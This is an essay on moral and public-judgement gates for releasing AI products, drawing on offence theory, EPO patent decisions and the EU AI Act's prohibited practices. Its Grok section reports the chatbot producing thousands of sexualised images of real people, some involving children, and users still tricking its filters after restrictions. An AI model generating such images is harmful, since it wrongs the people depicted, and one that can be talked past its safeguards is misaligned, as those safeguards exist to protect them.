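# Public-judgement and ethical gates on the commercial release of AI systems

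## Release gates that rest on moral judgement

A release gate is a check that an AI system must pass before anyone may sell it or offer it to the public. Medicines and aircraft have had such gates for decades, and their examiners mostly assess how likely the product is to injure someone, and how badly. An ethical gate requires a moral judgement instead. The examiner may have to decide whether the public would find the product abhorrent, whether its output is obscene, or whether its intended use is on a legislature's list of banned uses. Moral tests appear in European patent law, the EU's AI Act, China's rules for public AI services and the terms of the big app stores. Some campaigners want one for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

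One hypothetical product is an image editor that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a convincing nude. It is a nudification system, meaning an AI system that makes realistic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person without consent. Another is a chatbot that answers biology questions accurately and politely, including questions about how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Its transcripts contain no offensive language.

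The editor harms people one at a time, and anyone can see what is wrong with it. The chatbot is a non-offensive hazard, a danger whose outputs look ordinary or useful. It is also dual use, since the same answers can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. In the worst case it contributes to a catastrophic risk, a risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Whether a gate stops either or both depends largely on the test it applies.

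### The parts of a gate

A gate has six parts: the product it covers, the judge, the test, the evidence, the decision, and the sanction for a company that bypasses it. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how the AI Act sets out most of these for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for managing employees. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate how likely they are under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A conformity assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider then registers the system in an EU database and signs a declaration of conformity, after which it may put the system on the market. If the system later changes substantially, it must be assessed again.

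That gate depends on estimates of risk. A legislature could keep the rest of the gate but replace those estimates with a moral test. The table compares the three main kinds of moral test with a capability threshold, which is a measured level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or withholds release.

| Test | What the judge asks | The image editor | The chatbot |
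|---|---|---|---|
| Public-judgement test | Does the public find this acceptable, or would it? | Almost certainly stopped | Depends on what the public hears about it |
| Offensiveness test | Is the output obscene, degrading, hateful or otherwise objectionable? | Stopped | Passed |
| Ethical exclusion | Does this use or product belong to a barred category? | Stopped if the list covers it | Probably passed, as a general assistant |
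| Capability threshold | Has the system reached a set level of dangerous ability? | Passed | Stopped or safeguarded, if the measurement is sound |

The chatbot's result under a public-judgement test is the least obvious entry because it depends on how the chatbot is described. People will condemn it at once if they are told it will coach anyone through growing a pathogen, but hardly anyone will object if they are told it is a biology tutor, which is how a company would sell it. Both descriptions are true. The test can therefore catch a non-offensive hazard only after an expert has done the hard work of finding it and someone has told the judges about it.

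Ethical exclusions have a related weakness. As Fry notes, the AI Act's prohibitions define systems by what they do rather than by their technology. This works well for a product with one purpose, but a general chatbot has thousands, and whoever drafts the list must anticipate the dangerous ones.

Capability thresholds involve moral choices, as ethical gates do. Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin a list of tasks that every risk-based regulator must perform. Two of them are deciding whom the risk threatens and how much of it is tolerable, and experiments can't settle either question. Fry adds that the risks of some AI technologies can't be calculated, because nobody can work out the probability or the size of the bad outcome. A threshold differs from an ethical gate in that someone makes the moral choice beforehand, when setting the level, and whoever decides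 on the release then reads a measurement.

### Harm, offence and wrong

People who object to an AI product often fail to distinguish three complaints: that it damages someone, that it disgusts them, and that it is wrong. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated these. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, meaning the things in which that person has a stake. He defined offence as a disliked state of mind, such as disgust, shame or shocked sensibility. A bus passenger who has to watch a couple having sex across the aisle is typically offended but not harmed.

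Feinberg nonetheless thought that the state may sometimes punish people solely for causing offence. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) quotes his principle that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably be effective, and is probably necessary, in preventing serious offence to others. Because other considerations can outweigh that reason, Feinberg supplied a balancing test. The legislator weighs how intense and widespread the offence is against the importance of the conduct to the person doing it, its value to society (free expression always has some) and whether that person could do it at another time or place. Offence counts for less where people can easily avoid the sight, so pornography in an adult cinema counts for less than pornography on a billboard. Course notes from Pomona College mention a further limit, that punishments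 for mere offence should be light, on the scale of a parking ticket.

Feinberg thought it reasonable to prohibit conduct of little value if nearly everyone predictably takes intense offence at it, even if they have no good reason to. Simester and von Hirsch think this would justify far too many prohibitions. For example, as a city grows less tolerant, irritation with beggars spreads, and the case for a ban gets stronger under Feinberg's test even though the beggars have done nothing new. Simester and von Hirsch would therefore require that the conduct wrong someone as well as offend. A man in a Day-Glo orange tie may irritate a stranger without wronging him, but someone who deliberately insults another person, or forces strangers to witness his intimate life, does wrong them, and the victim can explain why without mentioning his own displeasure.

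Readers disagree about whether Feinberg had already met this demand. According to the Pomona College notes, he requires that the conduct violate somebody's rights. Simester and von Hirsch argue that he meets the requirement by definition, since he counts any act that causes an offended state without excuse as a wrong, and that he does not discuss it further. Their reading seems stronger, because a requirement that every unexcused offence meets automatically rules none of them out.

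The dispute has practical consequences for an AI gate. The image editor fails on every count because it sets back the interests of the person in the photograph, disgusts most people who learn of it, and wrongs her by using her body without her consent. It would wrong her even if she never found out and so took no offence. A chatbot that writes tasteless jokes for adults who ask for them offends many people who will never use it, but it is hard to name anyone it wrongs. A gate that tests only whether output is objectionable treats the two products alike.

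Feinberg posed a dilemma for anyone who wants to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses but whose description offends people. MIT OpenCourseWare sets it as an exercise. Such a person must either rely on the offence principle, which gives little weight to unseen acts, or admit that they want to punish immorality as such. Most people know most AI products only from a description in a headline or survey question, so much of the hostility that a public-judgement test picks up will be offence at a description.

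Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offence can produce more of it, by encouraging people to cultivate the sensibilities that the rules protect. If he is right, what counts as offensive is not fixed, and a release gate that tests for offensiveness may become stricter over the years without any change to its rules.

### Devlin and Hart on disgust

The alternative in Feinberg's dilemma, punishing immorality as such, is called legal moralism. The English judge Patrick Devlin gave its best-known modern defence, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to him. Their dispute was about sex, but both positions come up again whenever a rule makes public abhorrence a ground for refusing something.

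In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, because some private morality is "not the law's business". Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, attacked that principle but took no position on the recommendation. He pointed out that English criminal law does not accept the victim's consent as a defence to murder. If the law existed only to protect individuals, he argued, it would have no reason to refuse that defence, so it must also protect certain moral principles on which society rests. In his view, a society falls apart without shared ideas, just as it does without a government. He concluded that society may therefore act against vice just as it acts against treason, and that nobody can fix in advance an area of private life that the law may never enter.

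Devlin argued that lawmakers should identify society's morality by the standard of the man in the jury box, not by counting how many people hold each view. By this standard, a moral judgement belongs to society if any twelve men or women drawn at random could be expected, after discussion, to agree on it unanimously. He did not expect much reasoning from them, since the judgement might be "largely a matter of feeling", and he held that no society can do without "intolerance, indignation, and disgust". He considered disgust a good indication that conduct is approaching the limits of toleration, provided it is deeply felt and not manufactured.

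Popular summaries tend to leave out Devlin's qualifications, which makes him sound cruder than he was. He said that majority dislike is "not nearly enough" to justify a ban, and he required a deliberate judgement that the practice injures society. He also wanted the law to allow as much individual freedom as society's integrity permits and to respect privacy where possible. Because the limits of tolerance shift from one generation to the next, he thought the law should be slow to act in any new matter of morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* stresses that he treated immorality as only a provisional reason for a ban, which other considerations could defeat. It also corrects the common mistaken belief that he concluded private homosexual acts lay beyond toleration.

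Hart replied by distinguishing positive morality, the moral beliefs a group actually holds, from critical morality, the principles one can defend with reasons and use to judge those beliefs. Devlin's jurors report positive morality, and even their unanimous agreement may rest on ignorance or prejudice. Hart made the same point against the analogy with treason. Whether a society may do what it takes to preserve itself depends on what sort of society it is, and it might be better for one devoted to persecuting a minority to disintegrate.

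Hart's second complaint was about uncertainty. In 1961 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man named Shaw, who had published a directory of prostitutes, for conspiring to corrupt public morals. Hart read the case as making almost any joint activity criminal if a jury later thought it immoral, so nobody could know the law before acting. A developer facing a gate based on what the public would find abhorrent has the same difficulty, made worse because the product is new and the public has not yet formed a view. *The Crime-Makers*, a 1963 review of Hart's book in the Spectator, raises the further question of which morality is the recognised one when dozens are current in one country.

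Opinion on who won the Hart-Devlin debate has shifted. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to find Devlin's claims about social disintegration and treason indefensible, though he respected other parts of the case. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that well over half the contributors to a 2013 anniversary issue of a law journal thought Devlin had the better of the argument. The contributors were invited specialists, so their view doesn't settle the debate, but it does mean that a regulator who appeals to shared abhorrence is relying on a theory that still has scholarly support.

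Hart's distinction still seems to hold despite the change of mood. Disgust is decent evidence that something deserves a look, but it is weak evidence of whether there is a victim, and its absence is almost no evidence either way, as the polite chatbot illustrates. Devlin's own safeguards are worth keeping for the same reason, especially discussion before the verdict and the requirement to find injury.

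Applying these ideas to product approval needs some care, because all three men were writing about criminal punishment. Feinberg contrasted the criminal process, a "moral machine" that stigmatizes the people it convicts, with a professional licensing examination, which sorts candidates without condemning them. A release gate resembles the examination. A company that fails it loses sales, but nobody goes to prison, so a government can justify refusal on weaker grounds than a conviction. But an ethical gate requires the examiner to make a moral judgement, and developers who fail will take the result as an accusation.

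### The four outcomes

Feinberg observed that a licensing examination can err by qualifying the incompetent or by excluding the competent. A release gate can make the same two kinds of error, by letting a hazardous product through (a hazard missed) or by stopping a harmless one. It decides correctly when it stops a hazardous product (a hazard caught) or lets a harmless one through, which should be the most common outcome.

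Scoring a gate requires deciding what counts as a hazard, which revives the older dispute between Devlin and Hart. If a gate blocks a chatbot that writes tasteless jokes, a follower of Devlin might record a success, while a follower of Hart might record that the gate stopped a harmless product. Harm is the better common measure for comparing gates because both camps accept it as a reason to intervene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal moralists take harms very seriously because causing them is often a way of doing wrong. Evaluators can record offence that causes no harm in a separate column.

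The effects of a release gate are hard to count. A hazard it misses eventually harms people, which leaves a record, but a hazard it catches leaves no visible trace, and neither does a useful product it blocks. A product's absence also doesn't prove that the gate blocked it. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used a literature review, a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners to study why organisations decide against building AI systems or abandon them. They sorted the causes into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, technical trouble during development, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal worries. Academic work on responsible AI emphasises the ethical causes, but the real cases often had other causes. Even when an AI product disappears after a public outcry, the reason may be a lack of money.

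A ban can also push a product elsewhere rather than eliminate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "crime tariff", in which outlawing something people will seek anyway raises its price and attracts suppliers willing to break the law. If an undressing app disappears from the main stores and returns on an anonymous website, the ban has at best partly worked.

The outcomes also differ greatly in severity. A gate might stop ninety-nine undressing apps but pass one chatbot that gives real help with a pathogen. Its catch rate would be 99 per cent, and stopping those apps would matter to real people, but the gate could still have failed in the case with the highest stakes.

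### What "commercial release" leaves out

A gate at the point of sale applies late in a system's development. By then a developer has trained the model, tested it and quite possibly used it inside the company, all without needing a customer. Thieves can steal a model before it goes on the market, and a model under test can do damage if its test environment is connected to the outside world. Chappidi and Singh argue more generally that early decisions, including whether to build a system at all, shape the resulting system, and that research on responsible AI has focused much less on these decisions than on deployed systems.

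The wording of a rule can somewhat change when a gate applies. In Fry's account, the AI Act's assessment for high-risk systems comes before a system is "put into service or placed on the market". "Put into service" can cover uses where nobody sells anything, but it does not cover training.

Free publication is the other large gap. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer who posts the weights online for free has made no sale, so a test that covers only commercial products does not apply. If the rule does cover free distribution, the test has to come before the weights are posted. A regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot switch off copies of the weights that strangers have downloaded, and those strangers can remove the model's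 safeguards.

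## The abhorrence test in European patent law

Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, signed in 1973, bars patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to morality or to "ordre public", a French legal term that roughly means public order and safety. The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications, and its boards of appeal hear appeals against its decisions.

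A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, in return for a full public description of it. A company that is refused a patent may still sell the product wherever national law allows, and its competitors may copy it. A company that gets one may still need permission to sell, as the owner of a drug patent does from the medicines regulator. Article 53(a) is therefore a very weak release gate, and a refusal could even increase sales by letting more firms into the market. The test itself is unusually well developed, because the EPO has applied it to real inventions for more than thirty years, in written decisions that the losing side can appeal.

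### What the examiner has to decide

The treaty supplies no test, so examiners use the one in *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*, a passage in the European Patent Office's 2024 guidelines. They consider whether the public in general would probably regard the invention as "so abhorrent that the grant of patent rights would be inconceivable", and object only if this is clearly so. According to the guidelines, objections are likely only in "rare and extreme cases", of which anti-personnel mines are an obvious example.

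This public-judgement test sets a very high bar for refusing a patent. The public at large must find the invention so abhorrent that granting a patent would be inconceivable, so anger from one affected group is not enough, and many products that most people dislike would pass.

The boards of appeal use less dramatic wording, which comes from case T 356/93. Greenpeace wanted to revoke a patent on crops that Plant Genetic Systems, a biotechnology company, had engineered to survive a class of weedkillers. The European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995) defined "ordre public" as covering public security, people's physical integrity and the environment, so an invention likely to cause serious environmental damage fails the test. It defined morality as the accepted norms deeply rooted in European culture. An invention fails on this ground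 if exploiting it would breach conventionally accepted standards of conduct.

The first definition is close to a harm test. The second is based on what Hart called positive morality, though the board counted only deep-rooted norms.

Article 53(a) provides that a legal ban on exploiting an invention is not enough to make that exploitation immoral. The board added that legal permission is not enough to make it moral. It also read the exclusion narrowly, because the treaty's drafters had wanted patents to be available as widely as possible.

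Greenpeace lost on both parts. The board saw nothing more immoral in genetic engineering of plants than in traditional breeding, since both aim to change a plant's properties by introducing new genetic material. On the environment, Greenpeace had filed scientific papers describing how the crops might turn into weeds or pass their resistance to wild relatives. The board accepted that such things might happen but found no conclusive evidence that serious damage was likely. It summarised one paper as finding that the risk of damage was small but that the damage could be large. Arguments about catastrophic risk often have the same form, and here it was not enough. (The claims to the plants themselves failed anyway, because the treaty separately bars patents on plant varieties.)

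### Why opinion polls count for so little

Surveys seem a natural way to show what the public would find abhorrent, and Greenpeace produced two. In one, 82 per cent of Swedish farmers opposed genetic engineering, in particular "super crops" such as herbicide-resistant plants. In the other, 69 per cent of Swiss respondents opposed patents on animals and plants.

The board answered that polls can "scarcely be considered decisive" and gave five reasons:

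- Polls don't necessarily reflect norms that are deeply rooted in European culture.
- Their results can swing unpredictably within a short time, and the choice of questions and sample can easily steer them.
- Particular groups, such as farmers, tend to report their own interests or biases.
- Each invention needs a judgement on its own facts, so a useful poll would have to be about that invention, and running one for every case is hardly feasible.
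- Even a majority against patenting something is not a sufficient criterion for calling it immoral.

The second, third and fourth of these objections concern bad or expensive polls, and a well-designed survey of the general public about one invention would answer most of them. The other two would still apply, because they rest on the claim that a majority's current opinion is not the same as a culture's morality.

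Nine years later, in T 315/03, a different board agreed. Opponents of Harvard's patent on cancer-prone mice had argued that morality is what the majority thinks, and they too relied on polls. The board called such evidence "of very limited value". It also rejected the opponents' other standards, some economic and some religious, because none of them is generally accepted in Europe. The European Patent Office still includes both rulings on polls in the 2025 edition of its case-law book.

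The boards' distrust is reasonable, but it means an examiner must predict what the public would find abhorrent while giving little weight to the most direct evidence of what the public thinks. Devlin also distrusted counting heads, but his jurors at least had to discuss the matter and agree. The EPO has no jury, so in practice its officials imagine the public's reaction, and it is hard to show when they are wrong.

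### Weighing suffering against benefit

The Harvard case also produced a second test, which does not depend on anybody's reaction. Harvard's scientists had inserted a cancer-causing gene into mice so the animals would develop tumours for research. The examiners at first rejected the application. In 1990 a board of appeal sent it back (decision T 19/90) and told them to weigh the animals' suffering and possible environmental risks against the invention's usefulness to mankind. They did so and granted the patent in 1992.

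Anti-vivisection groups, Green politicians and a church association were among those who challenged the patent. By the time the dispute ended in 2004, the European Patent Office (EPO) also had a written list of moral exclusions for biotechnology, now called Rule 28. The main entries in the EPO's *List of exceptions (Rule 28)* are cloning people, altering the human germ line (the cells that pass genes to children), and using human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes. These three are ethical exclusions in the sense used here. A fourth entry covers genetic changes that are likely to make animals suffer without substantial medical benefit to people or animals.

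Harvard's patent therefore faced two balancing tests. Under the fourth entry, any likely suffering counts, however slight, and the applicant must show a likely medical benefit from the same animals that suffer. Harvard had claimed all rodents. The board found no evidence that giving tumours to squirrels, beavers or porcupines would bring any medical benefit, so that claim failed. A claim limited to mice passed because there was evidence of progress in cancer research.

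The broader test from 1990 allows more considerations, such as how much the animals suffer and whether researchers could do without them. The mice also passed this test. The opponents suggested cell cultures as an alternative but offered no evidence that these would work as well. The board was inconsistent about the degree of suffering. It first said that the test allows degree to count, but later said that ranking degrees of suffering would be distasteful and "effectively impossible". In practice, the presence of suffering, more than its degree, triggers the requirement to show a benefit.

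Weighing harm against benefit has also kept an invention from being patented. *The European Patent Office outlines a fragile ethical frontier* (Meshaka, 2025) describes an application for a drug made from the inflamed skin of rabbits infected with vaccinia virus. Six to ten rabbits had to die for each tablet, and in 2020 a board decided that the benefit did not justify this (T 1553/15). Other compounds that work by the same mechanism already existed, which was a key factor according to Mathys & Squire's *Application of Article 53(a) EPC* (2021).

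Few members of the public will have heard of that drug, so there would have been little public abhorrence to measure. The board could catch it with the weighing test because the harm and the benefit were both easy to establish. The rabbits would certainly die, and the board could compare the drug with its rivals. An opponent of a new AI system would seldom have facts this firm, especially about a disaster that has not happened.

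### Human-pig chimeras

In September 2024 a board of appeal refused a patent without weighing the invention's benefits (T 1553/22). The University of Minnesota had applied to patent a way of making chimeras, animals that contain cells from two species. The method involved deleting a gene that pig embryos need to make blood and blood vessels, then adding human stem cells to form them instead. The university hoped to test drugs and to grow human-like tissue for transplants, which are in critically short supply (IPKat, *Board of Appeal finds that human/pig chimeras are a risk*, 2025).

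According to Meshaka, the board found a "realistic possibility" that the human cells would also contribute to the animal's brain or to its eggs or sperm, and the university had not worded its claims to rule this out. The board held that the invention offended against human dignity. It relied on an EU directive on biotechnology patents, which gives the making of chimeras from human and animal germ cells or totipotent cells (cells that can grow into a whole individual) as an example of such an offence. Minnesota's cells were pluripotent (able to become many tissues but not a whole individual), so the directive's example did not literally fit, but as Potter Clarkson's *Comparing EPC Article 53(a) and US patent law in gene editing ethics* notes, the examination is not confined to formal categories.

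The obvious medical benefits made no difference. Mondaq's *The EPO Board of Appeal comments on the scope of the morality* reports that the board saw no leeway once an invention offends against life or human dignity. An applicant can therefore cite benefits to patients to justify animal suffering, but not to justify an offence to human dignity. Meshaka, writing for a French outlet that campaigns on biotechnology, doubts that dignity will remain a final safeguard if economic and political pressure shifts ethical standards.

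### The possibility of abuse

Most dangerous technologies also have a respectable use, and the European Patent Office (EPO) has a rule for these that is generous to applicants. The rule comes from a dispute over a drug mixture for putting animals down humanely (T 866/01). The patent covered the mixture itself, however it was used, and opponents pointed out that it could also kill people. According to their arguments, as recorded in the EPO's published decision, the panel that first heard the challenge applied the abhorrence test and found the patent, as originally granted, contrary to morality. The panel then upheld an amended version whose description referred to "lower" mammals. The opponents appealed because the patent still covered the same mixture.

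The board of appeal rejected their objection. It held that the mere possibility of abuse cannot justify refusing a patent, even if the abuse would be a crime as serious as killing a person. The guidelines have adopted this as a general rule for inventions that also have an acceptable use. They add that examiners of biotechnology applications should consider an immoral use only if the application describes or at least suggests it (an "avowed use").

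This seems to conflict with the chimera decision, where a possibility did count. The most likely explanation is that the human brain cells could have appeared when someone carried out Minnesota's method as described, without any abuse. The EPO's stem-cell rulings follow the same logic. If the only way to obtain a product at the filing date was to destroy human embryos, the applicant cannot avoid the exclusion by leaving that step out of the claims. The exclusion therefore covers wrongs inherent in the invention, but not those that a later user would have to choose to commit.

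To see what this means for dual use, suppose a company develops a new method for training an AI model to predict how changes in a virus's genes affect its behaviour. The patent application describes using the predictions to design vaccines, but someone else could use them to look for a more dangerous virus. If the method meets the ordinary requirements for a patent, such as novelty, the moral examination would go roughly as follows.

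1. The examiner checks the Rule 28 list, where no entry covers predicting the behaviour of viruses.
2. The examiner looks for the avowed use and finds vaccine design.
3. The examiner considers whether the public would find a patent on a vaccine tool inconceivable. It almost certainly wouldn't.
4. An opponent objects that terrorists could use the model. The examiner replies that this is a possibility of abuse and that a legitimate use exists.
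5. The opponent argues that the model threatens public security in itself. That argument needs evidence of a likely threat, and a small chance of an enormous loss would probably not be enough.

The method passes the abhorrence test. It would fail if the application presented it as a way of making weapons, but a competent patent attorney would not describe it that way.

The fifth step is harder than it looks because, according to the European Patent Office's *Breaches of "ordre public" or morality*, the office judges a moral objection as of the filing date, or an earlier priority date if there is one. Later evidence counts only if it bears on the situation on that date. If testers discover a dangerous ability in the finished model two years afterwards, the discovery may come too late to count.

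Careful drafting could even get a patent for the image editor that undresses people in photographs. An application that described making nude pictures of women without their consent would probably fail, but the same technique could be described as a way of estimating body shape for online clothes fitting, which is a legitimate use. How an invention was developed also matters little. In a case about an invention derived from traditional remedies by unfair means (T 2510/18), a board found the inventors' breach of trust immoral but upheld the patent because exploiting the finished invention was not immoral. By that reasoning, a company that trained its editor on stolen photographs might still get a patent.

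### Are AI practices banned by the EU unpatentable?

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of AI practices which, according to its preamble, contradict values such as human dignity, equality and democracy. Engel and Faber (2025), in *Die Patentfähigkeit verbotener Praktiken im KI-Bereich*, argue that these practices are not automatically unpatentable, even though the preamble's reasoning closely resembles Article 53(a).

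The paper starts from the treaty's proviso that a legal ban does not by itself make exploitation immoral. It then goes through the Act's prohibitions and finds that nearly all have exceptions, either in the operative text or in the preamble, so someone could lawfully exploit the inventions they cover in at least some circumstances. The exceptions also suggest that such inventions can be useful, which counts in their favour when an examiner weighs benefit against harm.

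They find one prohibition with no specific exception, the ban on AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. They still argue against automatic exclusion in this case, because the Act exempts scientific research and development in general, and some of that work counts as commercial exploitation under patent law. They published in August 2025, before the EU banned nudification systems, so their survey of the exceptions does not cover that ban.

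Examiners would still have to look at each application. Engel and Faber write in their English summary, *The patentability of prohibited practices in the field of AI*, that the intended use, as it objectively appears from the application, is what counts, and that an application suggesting a prohibited version deserves particular attention. They expect applicants to respond with disclaimers, which state that the patent does not cover the prohibited version.

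Their conclusion fits the case law well, though the step that relies on an exemption in the AI Act is weaker than the rest. The 1995 board held that legal permission doesn't prove that an invention is moral, so the exemption can't prove it either. At most, it makes it easier to show that the invention has a legitimate use. That will usually be enough for the applicant, given how the boards treat possible abuse.

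### The American approach

American patent law once had a similar moral test. In *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817), a court said that a patentable invention should not be injurious to the "sound morals of society". According to Potter Clarkson, a firm of patent attorneys, the doctrine slowly declined, partly because the Patent Act of 1952 reinforced a purely technical approach. In 1999, *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* confirmed that immorality is no ground for refusing a patent. One statutory exclusion remains, for claims directed to or encompassing a human organism. The United States leaves other ethical questions to regulators and legislators.

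The European and American patent systems may differ less for AI than they appear to, because an ordinary dual-use model would pass the moral test in Europe and would face none in the United States. Only the European applicant must take care over how the application describes the invention.

### Proposals to govern AI through patents

*Socially Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (Eskola, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Lapland, examines how the EPO could use Article 53(a) to exclude unethical AI inventions from patentability. Eskola argues that patents are instruments of public policy and that patent offices meet new technologies early, sometimes before public controversy begins. The thesis draws on past EPO cases and tries to develop a method for assessing AI inventions individually.

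Another possibility is to grant the patent and rely on its owner. Because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, the owner of an important AI technique could license it only to companies that accept safety conditions, or refuse to license it for undressing apps. This would affect products, which refusing the patent does not. But it works only if the owner is conscientious and willing to sue, while the patent lasts, and in the countries it covers. It also conflicts with Eskola's approach, since an office that refuses the patent on moral grounds leaves nobody with the power to impose conditions.

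The usual objection to a stronger Article 53(a), that patent examiners have neither the mandate nor the evidence to apply it, overstates the lack of mandate. In the Plant Genetic Systems case, the EPO panel that first heard Greenpeace's challenge said that its proceedings were not the proper forum for debating genetic engineering. But the board of appeal held that the office may not disregard Article 53(a), however difficult the judgement. The board agreed with Greenpeace that patent offices stand at a crossroads between science and public policy, but added that they do not stand there alone, because other authorities are responsible for assessing hazards.

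The complaint about evidence is harder to answer because inventors file early. The board noted that companies generally get patents on medicines using laboratory or animal data, before they have any results in people. An AI developer may likewise apply to patent a training method before building the model that makes the method dangerous. The examiner would have a description of the method but no finished system to test. Larger budgets and better-trained examiners would not change that unless the office also delayed its decision until the product was nearly ready for sale.

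A developer can also avoid the examination by not applying for a patent. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep the training method secret and still sell access. If the EPO became much stricter about AI, more companies would probably do this, and the public would lose the technical descriptions that patent applicants must now disclose.

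## The EU's list of prohibited AI practices and its ban on nudification systems

A legislature can avoid the guesswork of the abhorrence test by listing the uses it prohibits. The EU did this in Article 5 of the AI Act, whose original eight prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the official reason as "unacceptable risks".

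The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that later extended the list, describes the prohibited practices as particularly harmful and abusive, contrary to certain Union values and violating certain fundamental rights. Legislators made that judgement when they wrote the list, and nobody repeats it for each product. For example, an employer who installs emotion-detecting cameras in an office cannot defend them by showing that they harmed no workers.

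Article 5 is a much stronger gate than the patent rule because it bans companies from selling or using prohibited systems in the EU. Companies that breach it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025).

### The original eight practices

The table gives the eight practices in Malay Mail's order, with the detail that brings each under Article 5 and a similar use that Article 5 leaves alone. (Other laws, especially on data protection, may still forbid some of the uses in the last column.)

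| Practice | What brings it under the ban | A similar use outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people in public by camera | Police do it in real time | Police do it to prevent a specific terrorist attack |
| Social scoring | The score relies on personal data unrelated to the context | A lender scores applicants on their repayment history |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | The prediction relies solely on facial features or other personal characteristics | The assessment also uses verifiable facts about what the person did |
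| Building face databases from the internet or CCTV | The collection is indiscriminate | Someone collects pictures of one named person |
| Detecting emotions | It happens at work or in a place of education | A shop does it to customers |
| Manipulating behaviour | The methods are deceptive or subliminal | A company advertises openly |
| Exploiting age or disability | The system encourages potentially harmful behaviour | A talking toy teaches spelling |
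| Inferring politics or sexual orientation | The system works from biometric data, such as a face | The system works from what the person has written |

Hardly any of these technologies is illegal in itself. A call centre that uses voice software to check whether its staff sound cheerful breaks the law, but Article 5 does not stop it from using the same software on its customers. Even at work, the Act allows emotion detection for medical or safety reasons.

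The police exceptions are wider than the table shows. Dallmeier, a maker of security cameras, quotes three of them in *New EU guidelines on prohibited AI practices under the EU AI Act*: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding criminal suspects. Some activities fall outside the Act entirely, including national security and research done before a product reaches the market, according to Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws*.

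The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the eight practices in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively.

Most of the list concerns surveillance or judging people from data about them. None of the eight entries directly covered systems that make sexual pictures of real people, and within a year that omission had become a political problem.

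### The Grok images

Anyone on Elon Musk's social network X could use Grok, the chatbot of his AI company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, more and more people used it to change or remove the clothing in photographs of real people. Euronews (2026) reported that by early January Grok was creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and that dozens of them involved children.

Nobody knows how many sexualised images Grok produced in total. Oliver Marsh of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch told EESC Info, the newsletter of an EU advisory committee, that the research group AI Forensics had found tens of thousands of sexualising posts, and that the Center for Countering Digital Hate put the number potentially in the millions. The estimates may be closer than they seem, because researchers who collect posts see only some of them. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have produced a million in just over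 six days.

X at first blamed users for what they typed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. After the backlash, it limited the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked pictures of real people in "revealing clothing". Euronews found that users could still trick the system.

The Commission opened a formal investigation. It had fined X €120 million a month earlier for breaking transparency rules. A Commission spokesman called the images unacceptable and said that obeying EU law was an obligation. In mid-January, about 50 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the Commission to ban nudification apps from the EU market, according to Agerpres' *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* (2026). The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's data protection authority began a formal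 inquiry into X. Several countries restricted access to X.

Before the ban, two EU laws dealt with parts of the problem, but neither kept nudification tools off the market. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, but a label does not help a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude of her. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, could help only once somebody shared an image on a platform, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* stresses. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped to design the ban, explains in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he preferred to target the technology rather than reprimand platforms.

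### From scandal to regulation

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to make the AI Act easier for businesses to follow. The proposal contained no ban on nudification. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament included its own version at the same time. Statement's *EU crackdown on ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that on 18 March the committees in Parliament backed its version by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions.

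The two sides reached a deal on 7 May and signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the new prohibitions.

The same regulation postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as the duty to identify and estimate risks before sale, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that manages employees, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

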